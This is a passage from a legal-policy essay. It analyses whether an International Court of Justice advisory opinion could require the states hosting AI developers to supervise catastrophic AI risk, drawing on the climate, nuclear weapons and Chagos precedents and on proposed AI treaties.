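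Druzin and colleagues defend precaution against critics who object that it would sacrifice AI's certain benefits to avoid a speculative harm. They cite Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, who still accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. But advanced AI might also cure diseases, so delaying it could cause deaths too. That risk is a reason to choose the rules carefully, though a poor reason to have no rules.

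### The right to life

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, says that states must guard against "reasonably foreseeable" threats, including those from companies, and that a state can violate the article even if nobody dies. The danger need not be immediate; in a 2022 decision on Australia, the committee considered the effects of sea level rise 10 to 15 years ahead.

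One could argue that the United States breached Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to life, by failing to license and supervise AI developers. The United States ratified the covenant in 1992. In 2023 the White House updated its plan for AI research and referred to "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence" (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). On this argument, the government knew of the danger and could have regulated the developers.

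This argument is weakest on foreseeability. The sentence in the plan shows that officials thought the risk worth mentioning, but not that mass death was reasonably foreseeable. In cases about protecting particular people from violence, the European Court of Human Rights has required a "real and immediate risk" to life that the authorities knew or should have known about. If judges applied that stricter test to AI, disagreement among experts would seriously weaken the claim.

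The United States also rejects the committee's view that the duty can extend to people abroad. That objection matters less for a global catastrophe, which would also kill Americans. China has signed but not ratified the covenant, so an argument against China would have to treat the right to life as customary international law, as Druzin and colleagues do.

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, assume that states must protect people from catastrophic AI harm, and also cite the covenant's right to security of person. They leave open whether an AI system could be one of the "non-state actors" from whom a government must protect its people. A court could avoid that question, because the company that builds the system is certainly a non-state actor.

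### Due diligence, and the mines off Albania

Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, rely less on human rights. They wrote the chapter in 2021 and focused mostly on biased algorithms, disinformation and autonomous weapons, but their reasoning would also cover greater dangers. They find the due diligence standard in a "patchwork" of obligations, two of which apply very generally.

The court could find that states have two duties over AI developers. The first is not to knowingly allow their territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. This duty comes from *Corfu Channel*, the court's 1949 judgment on mines in Albanian waters that had badly damaged two British warships. The court held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. The second duty is to prevent significant harm across borders. The International Law Commission's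 draft articles on that duty expressly cover activities with "a low probability of causing disastrous harm".

Coco and Dias derive many measures from these duties, including assessments throughout a system's life, independent audits, ways to switch it off and operators trained to doubt it. They also reject unpredictability as a defence, because a government that knows AI can behave unexpectedly is already on notice of the risk.

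Coco and Dias write that a state breaches either duty only after harm occurs and, for cross-border harm, only if it then fails to compensate the victim. That would make the law nearly useless against a catastrophe, because there might be nobody left to pay or to sue afterward. The climate opinion suggests that a breach can come before harm, at least in environmental cases, because the judges treated the failure to exercise due diligence as the wrong.

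### A host state and its developer

An example makes it easier to test the reasoning in the International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025). Suppose a company in a wealthy host state is training a system to do most AI research by itself, including designing its successors. The state has no law on such systems, and its officials have no right to see the company's test results. Outside experts estimate a one in 10,000 chance that the system will escape control and cause 80 million deaths, most of them abroad.

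The court considers probability and severity together. Multiplying them gives 8,000 expected deaths. By comparison, a chemical plant with a one in ten chance of an accident that kills 500 people across the border has an expected toll of 50, and hardly any government would let it open without an inspection. So a very small probability is not enough to decide the matter in the host state's favour.

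The court set no numerical threshold, though, and did not tell anyone to multiply the probability of a harm by its size. The expected toll also depends heavily on a probability estimate that nobody can check. If the true chance were one in ten million, the expected toll would be eight. A judge would more likely ask whether there is credible evidence for the danger. An international chamber for seabed disputes used a similar test in 2011, when it required precaution wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

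Eighty million deaths would meet any test of significant harm, but a loss of control that kills nobody is harder to classify, because lawyers would have to say what injury another state had suffered.

**Scientific knowledge.** States must actively seek the information they need, and the International Law Commission expects them to keep up with new technology. In this example, the company holds most of the evidence, in its unreleased models and internal tests. A government that has never given itself the power to see it cannot easily plead ignorance. This part of the climate reasoning transfers best to AI, because the duty is clear and a rich state can meet it at little expense.

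A state would be responsible for its own failure to regulate AI developers, as it would be for failing to regulate an oil company. Voluntary promises from developers would probably not be enough, since the court expects states to make rules and enforce them vigilantly. The standard would also be demanding for the states that host the leading developers, because those states are among the richest and most technically capable in the world.

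**Precaution** added little in the case of the 500-million-barrel oil field, because the main science was settled. It matters a great deal for AI, because researchers disagree about the danger. The host state could not postpone all action until they agreed, but precaution alone would not determine whether it should require an inspection, a delay or a ban.

**Risk assessment.** Due diligence might require a risk assessment before a company releases an AI system, or even before it starts training one. Waiting until release could be too late, because a system might do harm while the company is still using it internally. Norway's late assessments of oil fields raised a similar problem. But the duty to assess environmental impact is supported by decades of practice, and nothing comparable exists for AI. The court would probably leave much of the assessment's content to national law, as it did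 for the climate.

A state that plans a hazardous activity may have a duty to notify those it could affect, which for AI means everyone. The state would invoke trade secrets and national security as reasons not to. Druzin and colleagues cite a useful precedent, a dispute between Ireland and Britain over a nuclear fuel plant. In 2001 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that "prudence and caution" required the two governments to exchange information about the plant's risks. Judges could more easily require notification of a serious accident, or of a test that reveals a dangerous ability, than of every large training run.

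**Co-operation.** The host state will argue that if it holds its company back, a rival will build the system anyway. Oil producers make the same argument, and the court's reasoning in the Bosnian genocide case counts against both. The argument is somewhat stronger for AI, because a replacement developer might be more reckless, so restraint could conceivably increase the danger, whereas a replacement barrel of oil does about as much damage as the original. That is a reason not to stop the company unilaterally, but it does not excuse the state from supervising the company or trying to agree limits with the rival.

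### Does the duty stop at the environment?

All of this assumes that the duty to prevent harm covers harm from AI. The court stated the duty for the environment, and a host state would certainly argue that it doesn't apply to other kinds of harm.

There are good arguments that the duty to prevent significant harm extends beyond environmental harm. The duty grew out of the broader principle that states must take care over what happens on their territory, which the court applied to naval mines in *Corfu Channel*. The International Law Commission listed human health, industry and property along with the environment when it explained what counts as significant harm. Coco and Dias quote the commission's rapporteur, who wrote in 1983 that there was "never an intention" to limit the subject to ecological questions. The court itself took a broad view of the environment in 1996, when it included people's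 living space and health.

The host state could reply that *Corfu Channel* is different. The mines in that case were already in the water and Albania must have known about them, whereas a government that hosts an AI company knows only of a disputed possibility of harm. The host state could add that the commission confined its draft articles to the physical effects of physical uses of territory. Hardly any state has said that the duty covers the development of AI, so there is also little practice to support a customary rule.

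The judges would probably extend the duty to AI systems that could cause deaths or physical destruction in other countries, because it would be strange if a state had to take care over a factory's fumes but not over a system that could kill far more people. The judges would be more cautious about extending it to systems that could harm a society's institutions or independence.

Jurisdiction could also be difficult. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model. The local firm's liability for bad advice may be fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. A catastrophe caused by a model that anyone can download would raise the same problem. The climate opinion left a similar question open about oil that one country extracts and another burns. The developer's home state would have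 had its best chance to act before the model was released, so a court could reasonably focus on the decision to release it.

### No Paris Agreement for AI

Climate lawyers can point to treaties that nearly every state has joined. The closest AI equivalent is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the first binding treaty on the technology's risks. Its drafters chose general principles and did not address human extinction. The treaty requires parties to consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or ban, but not to impose one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists other efforts, such as a code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process, and reports that many researchers think them insufficient.

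A court therefore could not ask whether a host state's national plan for AI was ambitious enough, because no treaty requires one. States have not agreed on a goal for AI either. IISD's *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action* notes that the judges adopted 1.5°C as the standard even though that much warming is not considered safe. States had agreed to try not to exceed that limit, so the court could measure their conduct against it. The nearest equivalent for AI is a proposal made by a group of scientists at a 2024 meeting in Beijing that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. A judge might find the proposal sensible, but governments have not agreed to it.

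The absence of a treaty would help the sponsors of a request in one respect. A host state could not argue, as high emitters did about the climate, that specialised treaties displace general law. It also could not argue that complying with a treaty suggests compliance with customary law.

National law could fill part of the gap, because due diligence reflects what careful governments do. In 2025 California required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among the risks that developers should assess. If more governments adopt rules like these, a government without them will find it harder to defend its inaction as reasonable. There are too few such rules now to prove that customary law requires any particular safeguard.

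### A stand-in for the IPCC

The judges in the climate case emphasised the role of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) at the outset, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) observed. The IPCC has assessed the science for more than three decades, and governments approve its summaries line by line, which makes it hard for them to dispute those summaries in court.

AI has two newer bodies that might serve as a scientific source. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the research on general-purpose AI and first appeared in full in January 2025. It is the better source for now, but the experts who write it control the text, so a host state can say that it never accepted the findings. The first edition also recorded wide disagreement among experts about loss of control, which some considered implausible, some considered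 likely, and others considered modestly likely but worth attention because of its severity.

The UN's scientific panel on AI has a stronger claim to speak to all governments. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and publish a report each year. But the panel deals only with civilian AI and is not allowed to prescribe policy. It will also need years to gain the standing that the IPCC has.

On warming, the judges had broad agreement that the harm is real and that its cause is known. Neither body can give them that on AI, and Tran writes that the likelihood, causes and timing of catastrophic AI harm all remain contested. Still, the two bodies could establish that the danger is plausible and that serious researchers are worried about it. Under the precautionary approach, that may be enough for a court to find that a government should investigate and supervise, but it would not support a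 particular limit on how powerful a system may be.

The host states' own statements may be better evidence than either body's reports. At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Two months earlier, Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had told the General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A later government may disagree, but it cannot easily claim that its state was unaware of the danger.

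### A harm that nobody has suffered yet

Greenhouse gases were already doing significant harm when the court gave its climate opinion, whereas a catastrophe from AI is still a prediction. Lawyers have faced the same problem with solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It could disrupt monsoons or damage the ozone layer, but nobody has deployed it on a large scale.

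*Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?* (Sulyok, 2025) describes three ways lawyers can read the duty to prevent harm in such a case. On the strictest reading, states may not deploy a technology unless they can exclude significant harm to other countries. A middle reading allows the technology with safeguards, such as assessments and full disclosure. On the weakest, the law only manages the side effects. Sulyok prefers a strong version and rejects the weakest because a duty to prevent harm should do more than clean up afterwards.

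Two months before the climate opinion, Sulyok conceded that no judgment had found a breach of the duty to prevent where no harm had occurred. The climate opinion makes such a finding easier to defend, but a host state could still cite the Bosnian genocide judgment, where the court said that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. The sponsors would reply that the judges have described the climate duty differently, and that a rule that takes effect only after an irreversible disaster cannot prevent that disaster.

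The middle reading suits AI best. A developer can't exclude every possible disaster, so the strictest reading would amount to a ban on advanced AI, and states have given no sign that they accept one. Geoengineering is also an easier case for a court than AI, because its physical side effects are much better understood and fall clearly within environmental law.

Sulyok leaves open whether research requires as much care as deployment. The distinction is fairly clear for geoengineering, because a computer simulation can't alter the monsoon. It is less clear for AI, because building the system may itself create the danger, which weakens any claim that "mere research" needs no supervision.

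### What would take the place of an oil licence?

In the climate opinion, the judges named fossil fuel production, consumption, licences and subsidies. Most governments do not license the training of AI systems, so the closest equivalent to carelessly granting a licence may be failing to require one. A total failure to regulate would be the simplest basis for a finding against a state, because the omission is plainly the state's own and a claimant would not have to trace the danger to a particular official decision.

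The case would be even more straightforward if a ministry or the armed forces trained the dangerous system in a state laboratory, because the conduct would be the state's and the government could not blame a company. But secrecy would make it difficult to prove what the laboratory had done.

Permits for data centres are the closest parallel to fossil fuel licences, because in both cases a public authority approves a large, visible project at an early stage. But a data centre has many uses, from forecasting the weather to training a dangerous system, whereas an oil field only produces oil. The local officials who approve a data centre also usually consider its power, water and noise. A permit alone would therefore be weak evidence against the state. The evidence would be much stronger if the authority knew that the centre was for a particular high-risk training run and nobody in government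 had looked at the risk.

The same goes for subsidies. A tax break for all data centres reveals little about how carefully a state treats catastrophic AI risk, whereas a grant with no safety conditions for a system that can improve itself could be part of a failure to act appropriately. Public contracts are similar, but they also give the government leverage, because a ministry that buys a developer's products can demand test results as a condition of the sale. A state that is a major customer will therefore find it harder to claim that it had no means of influence.

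A court could find that a state should consider the risk before it licenses the export of advanced chips. An official decides whether a named buyer abroad may have a certain amount of computing power, which is a more specific decision than most of those about data centres. The exporting state resembles an oil exporter, because the dangerous activity takes place in another country. But the judges in the climate case did not settle how far an exporter is responsible for what its customers do, and using a chip, unlike burning oil, usually does no harm.

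### Which findings to expect

If the General Assembly asked a carefully worded question, the judges would very probably say that existing international law applies to AI developers' activities and that host states must use due diligence to prevent mass death in other countries. There is perhaps a two-in-three chance that they would add a statement like paragraph 427 of the climate opinion, saying that a state's failure to take appropriate action, including by leaving the most dangerous development wholly unregulated, may be an internationally wrongful act. They would probably also say that scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction and that states must co-operate.

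It is arguable whether a state must require an independent assessment before a company trains an AI system. The climate opinion supports some form of assessment, but the court would need to extend an environmental practice to a new subject, and it might say only that an assessment helps to show due diligence. It is also arguable whether states must tell other governments about serious accidents, and whether host states owe these duties to all states. Human survival concerns every country at least as much as the atmosphere does, but the court might hesitate to recognise an obligation to all states for a danger on which experts disagree.

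The court is unlikely to require states to ban the training of advanced systems, or to set a maximum level of risk or computing power. It gave no such figure for fossil fuels, even though it had a temperature goal and decades of agreed science to work from. It is equally unlikely to require that developers prove their systems are safe, or to hold that every chip export or data centre permit needs a review for catastrophic risk.

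## Would an AI opinion restrain the states that host the developers?

In 1996 the court gave an opinion on nuclear weapons, another dangerous technology that a few powerful states control. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law permits the threat or use of these weapons "in any circumstance". Thirty years later, every state that had them then still has them. This is the best available evidence that an opinion on AI would not, by itself, stop the United States or China from developing the most dangerous systems.

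Like the climate request, the nuclear request grew out of a campaign. More than 500 organisations pushed for it, led by groups of doctors, lawyers and peace activists, according to Peace and Health Blog's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion* (2026).

### What the judges decided about nuclear weapons

The judges found no rule that specifically authorises nuclear weapons and, by 11 votes to 3, no rule that bans them completely. They therefore turned to the general law of armed conflict, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid causing unnecessary suffering. Most of those rules are older than the atomic bomb, but the judges said they cover all weapons, including "those of the future", and quoted Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States accepting that they apply to nuclear arms (International Court of Justice, 1996). The passage would help rebut a host state's claim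 that AI is too new for existing law.

The court's main conclusion was that using nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but that it could not say whether their use would be lawful or unlawful "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. The fourteen judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, so President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote decided it.

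The seven judges who voted against did so for opposing reasons, so the tie does not mean that half the judges thought nuclear weapons lawful. Three of the seven, Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, had also voted against the finding that no complete ban exists. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, Vice-President Schwebel thought some nuclear threats were plainly lawful, and gave the example of one that may have deterred Iraq from using chemical weapons in the Gulf War.

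The judges left the extreme case open partly because every state has a right to survive, and partly because they felt unable to ignore nuclear deterrence, a policy that an "appreciable section of the international community" had followed for years. Judge Shi, who voted with the president, objected to the second reason. He considered deterrence a political policy with no legal value and thought the court should not give extra weight to the practice of a few strong states.

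That objection matters for AI because a host state could claim that its survival depends on building the most capable systems before a rival does. Judges gave weight to deterrence in 1996 and might give weight to this claim too.

Finally, the judges ruled on disarmament negotiations, which the assembly had not asked about. Article VI of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty commits its parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. The court held unanimously that states must both pursue such negotiations and conclude them.

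### What followed

The nuclear states did not do so. The American and Russian arsenals shrank, but treaty cuts had begun years before the opinion. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile in 2021, and China has been expanding its arsenal quickly. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, about 50 years before the opinion.

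In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear devices, sought a binding judgment on the duty to negotiate. It filed claims against all nine nuclear-armed states, but only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction. In October 2016 the court dismissed the cases against those three because it found no dispute between the parties. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which supported the lawsuits, the vote was eight to eight in the British case, with the president again casting the deciding vote, and nine to seven in the other two.

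The International Court of Justice's press release *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016) shows how strictly the court tested whether a dispute existed. The Marshall Islands had told a conference in Mexico that states with nuclear arsenals were failing in their legal duties. The judges decided that this did not establish a dispute with Britain, because the statement was too general, did not describe any British conduct, and was made at a conference Britain did not attend. Alvarez-Jimenez, in *A Recent Nuclear Weapons Fiasco by the International Court of Justice*, wrote that the court had "bowed to nuclear weapons States". A government that hopes to sue over AI should make its complaint specific by naming the developer and the missing safeguard.

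The opinion had more influence on states without nuclear weapons. Burroughs (2016), in *Looking Back*, credits it with shaping how governments used international law in a diplomatic campaign about the human effects of nuclear war. That campaign led to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In the preamble, the negotiators cited the court's unanimous finding on disarmament (Global Issues, *Building Blocks for Nuclear Ban Treaty*, 2020). They also went further than the judges had, since the preamble calls "any use" of nuclear weapons contrary to the law of armed conflict, with no exception for extreme self-defence, as Chatham House notes.

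The treaty came 21 years after the opinion, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it, so it binds only states without the weapons. *New Hope for Nuclear Disarmament or Much Ado About Nothing* (2017) traces the treaty to humanitarian ideals but reports considerable disagreement about its practical impact.

An opinion on AI could be more or less effective than one on nuclear weapons. A government can supervise an AI company without giving up the company's products, so the court would be asking host states for much less than disarmament. But the nuclear states had already signed a treaty promising to negotiate, and most still did not comply. No host state has made an equivalent promise about AI.

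### Why Britain agreed to give up Chagos

The court's 2019 opinion on the Chagos Archipelago had a clearer effect on a powerful state. Britain separated these Indian Ocean islands from its colony of Mauritius in 1965, before Mauritian independence, and removed the inhabitants to make way for an American military base on the largest island, Diego Garcia. The court concluded that the separation was unlawful, that Britain's continued administration was a wrongful act, and that Britain must end it as rapidly as possible.

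Britain at first refused to comply. In a November 2019 statement, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *British Indian Ocean Territory* (2019), the government told Parliament that the opinion was not binding and that the assembly's resolution endorsing it created no obligations. Three years later Britain opened negotiations with Mauritius. In May 2025 it signed a treaty that recognises Mauritian sovereignty over all the islands but lets Britain keep control of Diego Garcia for at least 99 years.

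The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of what changed. In 2021 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea let Mauritius go ahead with a case against the Maldives over their maritime boundary, on the basis that the Chagos islands belonged to Mauritius. Britain was not a party, but it now had reason to expect to lose a binding case. The same year the Universal Postal Union stopped accepting the territory's stamps for international mail. The loss was trivial, but it showed that a UN body could restrict what Britain did because of a non-binding opinion. Officials feared that a binding judgment would affect the base's communications, flights and contractors. After failing to talk Mauritius out of its legal campaign, they decided by mid-2022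 that only negotiations would end it.

The government made this argument to defend its own deal, so it may have overstated the legal danger. Policy Exchange, a London think tank, rejected the argument in *The Chagos Debacle*. A British minister also said that the opinion "was not the only long-term challenge" (Doughty, 2025, *British Indian Ocean Territory*). Even so, Britain probably would not have opened talks on sovereignty in 2022 without the opinion and the rulings that followed it.

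Britain still administers the islands, however. ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had welcomed the treaty, but that in January 2026 the president called it "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY", and that the bill needed to ratify it ran out of time in Parliament. Doughty (2026) confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that Britain will not ratify the treaty until the United States is content. In November the British and Mauritian prime ministers promised a joint plan by the end of December, according to allAfrica's *Navin Ramgoolam et Andy Burnham visent une feuille de route d'ici décembre* (2026). Burnham has since spoken of a "recast" of the deal.

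Several conditions made the partial success possible. The court had found one named state in breach over one piece of territory. Mauritius was a determined claimant with a credible route to a binding judgment. Britain needed the cooperation of international bodies and, according to Chatham House's *UK ratification of the Chagos Archipelago treaty will not violate international law* (2026), relies on its reputation for respecting international law. It could also comply without losing the base, which it valued most.

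Few of these conditions would hold for AI. An opinion would not name any state, and neither the United States nor China accepts the court's compulsory jurisdiction, so neither would have to fear a binding case. An AI developer needs chips and electricity far more than it needs recognition from a UN agency. The United Kingdom is the exception among the leading host states, because it has accepted the court's jurisdiction, with conditions, and has responded to legal pressure in the past.

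The American role in Chagos is also discouraging. The Institute for Security Studies' *Mauritius* (2026) argues that the legal campaign persuaded Britain to negotiate but cannot compel the United States to accept new arrangements. The United States stopped the remedy even though it was not the state the court had found in breach.

### Could the court answer in time?

The General Assembly requested the climate opinion four years after the students began their campaign, and the Court took almost 28 months to deliver it. OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks before the Assembly's vote. By the week of the opinion, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which are set for the world's best school students, and AI has since advanced far beyond that level.

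Under Article 103 of its rules, the court must take all necessary steps to speed up the procedure if the body requesting the opinion says it needs an urgent answer.

| Subject of opinion | Request | Answer | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's wall in occupied Palestinian territory | December 2003 | July 2004 | 7 months |
| Israel's obligations towards UN agencies and aid | December 2024 | October 2025 | 10 months |
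| Nuclear weapons | December 1994 | July 1996 | Almost 19 months |
| Chagos Archipelago | June 2017 | February 2019 | 20 months |
| Climate change | March 2023 | July 2025 | Almost 28 months |

The assembly asked for the nuclear opinion "urgently" and still waited a year and a half. The two fast opinions concerned one state's conduct in one place, during a crisis the UN had already documented in detail. An AI case would attract dozens of governments and require the judges to learn a technical subject on which experts disagree. Twelve to 18 months is a reasonable guess for an accelerated AI case, and ten would be very fast.

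The campaign before the vote could easily take longer than the case. If a government started campaigning in January 2027, won a vote within a year and the court answered ten months later, the opinion would arrive in November 2028. At the pace of the climate campaign and proceedings, it would arrive in about May 2033.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite independent experts in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* whose median dates for AI automating its own research and development range from 2028 to 2033. They write that AI might become substantially superhuman within months or a few years after that. AI has advanced quickly since they collected those forecasts, so a campaign should plan for the early end of the range. Even on the fastest schedule, an opinion might then arrive only as the most important decisions were being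 made, and on the slow one it would probably come too late to influence them.

There are two reasons not to dismiss a request on timing alone. First, a duty of due diligence doesn't expire when a new model is released, so an opinion delivered in 2029 would still apply to whatever companies were building then, provided humans still controlled it. Second, governments that took part in the proceedings would have to state in writing what they think the law requires of them. The nuclear states did this in 1995, when they accepted that the law of armed conflict covers their weapons. A statement by a host state that it must supervise dangerous AI development would be useful to its legislators long before the judges replied.

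### How an opinion could work without enforcement

National courts would help least in the United States and China, the host states where they matter most. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that even a binding judgment of the International Court of Justice was not automatically enforceable in American courts. An advisory opinion would have even less force. Chinese courts are not independent of the ruling party and would be very unlikely to restrain a project that it supported.

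Courts in countries that supply the host states are more promising. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government licenses their export. In *Urgenda*, Dutch judges ordered the government to make deeper emissions cuts, and in October 2025 the Dutch supreme court told it to reassess a licence for exporting fighter-jet parts to Israel. A campaign group could cite an AI opinion in a similar challenge to a chip machine licence. It might well lose, because each machine also makes chips for many harmless purposes, but the government would at least have to explain how it had considered the risk.

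An opinion could also give officials who already want to act a legal argument for doing so. Christopher Greenwood, a former judge of the court, told a UK Parliament committee that any state would find it very difficult to ignore an almost unanimous opinion. Brown (2025), a judge at the law of the sea tribunal, writes that such opinions limit states' freedom to judge the legality of their own actions. Suppose a safety official wants the power to inspect a developer's unreleased models, and the finance ministry objects that this will drive investment abroad. The official could reply that without that power the government may be breaching international law. This argument works best for cheap measures and in governments that listen to their lawyers, so it is currently more useful in the UK than in the US.

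The effect of stigma is harder to predict. Global Issues credits the nuclear ban treaty with helping to delegitimise nuclear weapons, but many people use AI every day and like it. Campaigners would therefore have to attach the stigma to particular conduct, such as training a self-improving system without letting any outsider examine it. Unlike a nuclear arsenal, an AI company has investors, employees and customers who might care about that.

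### How a request could backfire

The worst outcome in court would be an answer that host states could read as permission. This happened to some extent with the court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Bedjaoui insisted that nobody should take the court's statement of uncertainty about extreme self-defence as "leaving the way open" to recognising nuclear weapons as lawful. Judge Guillaume read the same statement as implicit recognition that deterrence is legal, reasoning that states are free to act as they see fit where the law is silent. Nearly three decades later, the Arms Control Association published an article that still urged governments to move beyond the court's uncertainty.

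The AI equivalent would be a statement that the court cannot determine whether a state may develop a dangerous system when its survival is at stake. The chance of something like this is perhaps one in five. Sponsors could reduce that chance by asking only about the supervision of civilian developers, since a request about AI development "in any circumstance" would invite the judges to consider war.

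A vague answer is more likely but less harmful. If the judges said only that states must use due diligence, a host state could point to its existing measures and carry on. It would have no more freedom than before, but the campaigners would have worked for several years to get an answer that changed little.

The United States would almost certainly defy the opinion openly if the current administration were still in office. Chagos shows that a government that first refuses to comply may later change its position, but also that advisory opinions provoke a backlash when national security is involved. Policy Exchange warned that a majority in the assembly and the court could one day "purport to outlaw" sending military information by satellite. American opponents would make a similar argument about AI, and might use the opinion as a reason to reject milder forms of cooperation.

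The most serious danger is to relations between the United States and China. If China supported the request and the United States opposed it, American officials could see any international limit on AI as a Chinese attempt to slow the United States down. China might then refuse private concessions it could otherwise have made. This is a version of the Bodansky–Biniaz objection to the climate opinion, but it is more worrying for AI because an effective agreement depends so heavily on these two governments.

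Some states made the same prediction in the nuclear case, arguing that an answer could harm disarmament talks. The court answered anyway, and two months later the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The United States and China both signed it the day it opened for signature, although neither has ratified it. Negotiators had nearly finished the text when the court gave its opinion, so this is only modest evidence that a court and a negotiation can proceed side by side.

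### Would an opinion help or hinder a treaty?

An opinion could not provide most of what would be needed to control catastrophic AI development, such as a limit on computing power, an inspectorate, or compensation for a country that gives up a lead. Governments can establish all three by agreement, and researchers have proposed how.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes that states agree first on general aims and then on protocols for urgent problems. Its safety protocol would sort AI systems by risk. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, and higher-risk ones would need a licence based on common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could build very high-risk systems, and nobody could build extreme-risk systems until adequate safety measures existed. A core group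 of states could start before others joined.

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, have proposed and drafted a much stricter agreement. It would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a trillion trillion, and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Inspectors would track advanced chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

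| | Advisory opinion | CIGI convention | Superintelligence agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose agreement it needs | A majority in the General Assembly | A core group of states, later all states | The United States and China, then nearly all others |
| What it could require | Due diligence in general terms | Licences, a joint laboratory and some prohibitions | Fixed limits on training and research |
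| Who would check | Nobody | An international agency | Inspectors and national intelligence services |
| Main obstacle | Host states can ignore it | Host states may not join | No political will yet, as Scher and colleagues accept |

Of the three options in the table, the opinion looks weak but is the only one that the host states cannot prevent by refusing to take part. This helps the other 190 or so countries, which would share the consequences of a catastrophe but have almost no say in whether one happens.

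The nuclear precedent suggests that an opinion would help such countries negotiate with one another. Those negotiations led to a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but only states that had none joined it. A similar AI treaty might achieve more, because some of the states likely to join control things the developers need. The Netherlands and Japan make essential chipmaking equipment, and if a treaty committed them to sell it only to supervised customers, it would affect even host states that had refused to sign. Both countries would face heavy American pressure not to join.

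An opinion is less likely to get the United States and China to negotiate. In 1996 the court could rely on a written promise to negotiate. For AI it would have only the general duty to cooperate, which the judges said in the climate opinion does not oblige states to conclude a treaty. The chance that an opinion alone would lead either government to halt a training run is probably below one in 20. It is considerably more likely to contribute to a later agreement, for example by providing an accepted principle that states are responsible for their developers.

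A request for an advisory opinion would compete with treaty talks less than one might expect, and mainly for diplomats' time. Small and medium-sized states would run the court campaign, while the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues depends on the two largest powers. The CIGI proposal would face more competition, because Costa Rica or Switzerland could plausibly be asked to lead both efforts with the same few lawyers.

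The two routes could also support each other if the negotiators planned for it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues' protocol includes a mechanism for settling disputes. If members accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction under that mechanism, one member could sue another for failing to supervise a developer and obtain a binding judgment. The court could use its earlier opinion as a guide to the law.

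If the United States and China began serious talks on limits, the sponsors should probably delay their request, since even a small risk to those talks would outweigh the benefit an opinion could bring. Without such talks, waiting would protect nothing and use up time, which may be short according to the forecasts above.
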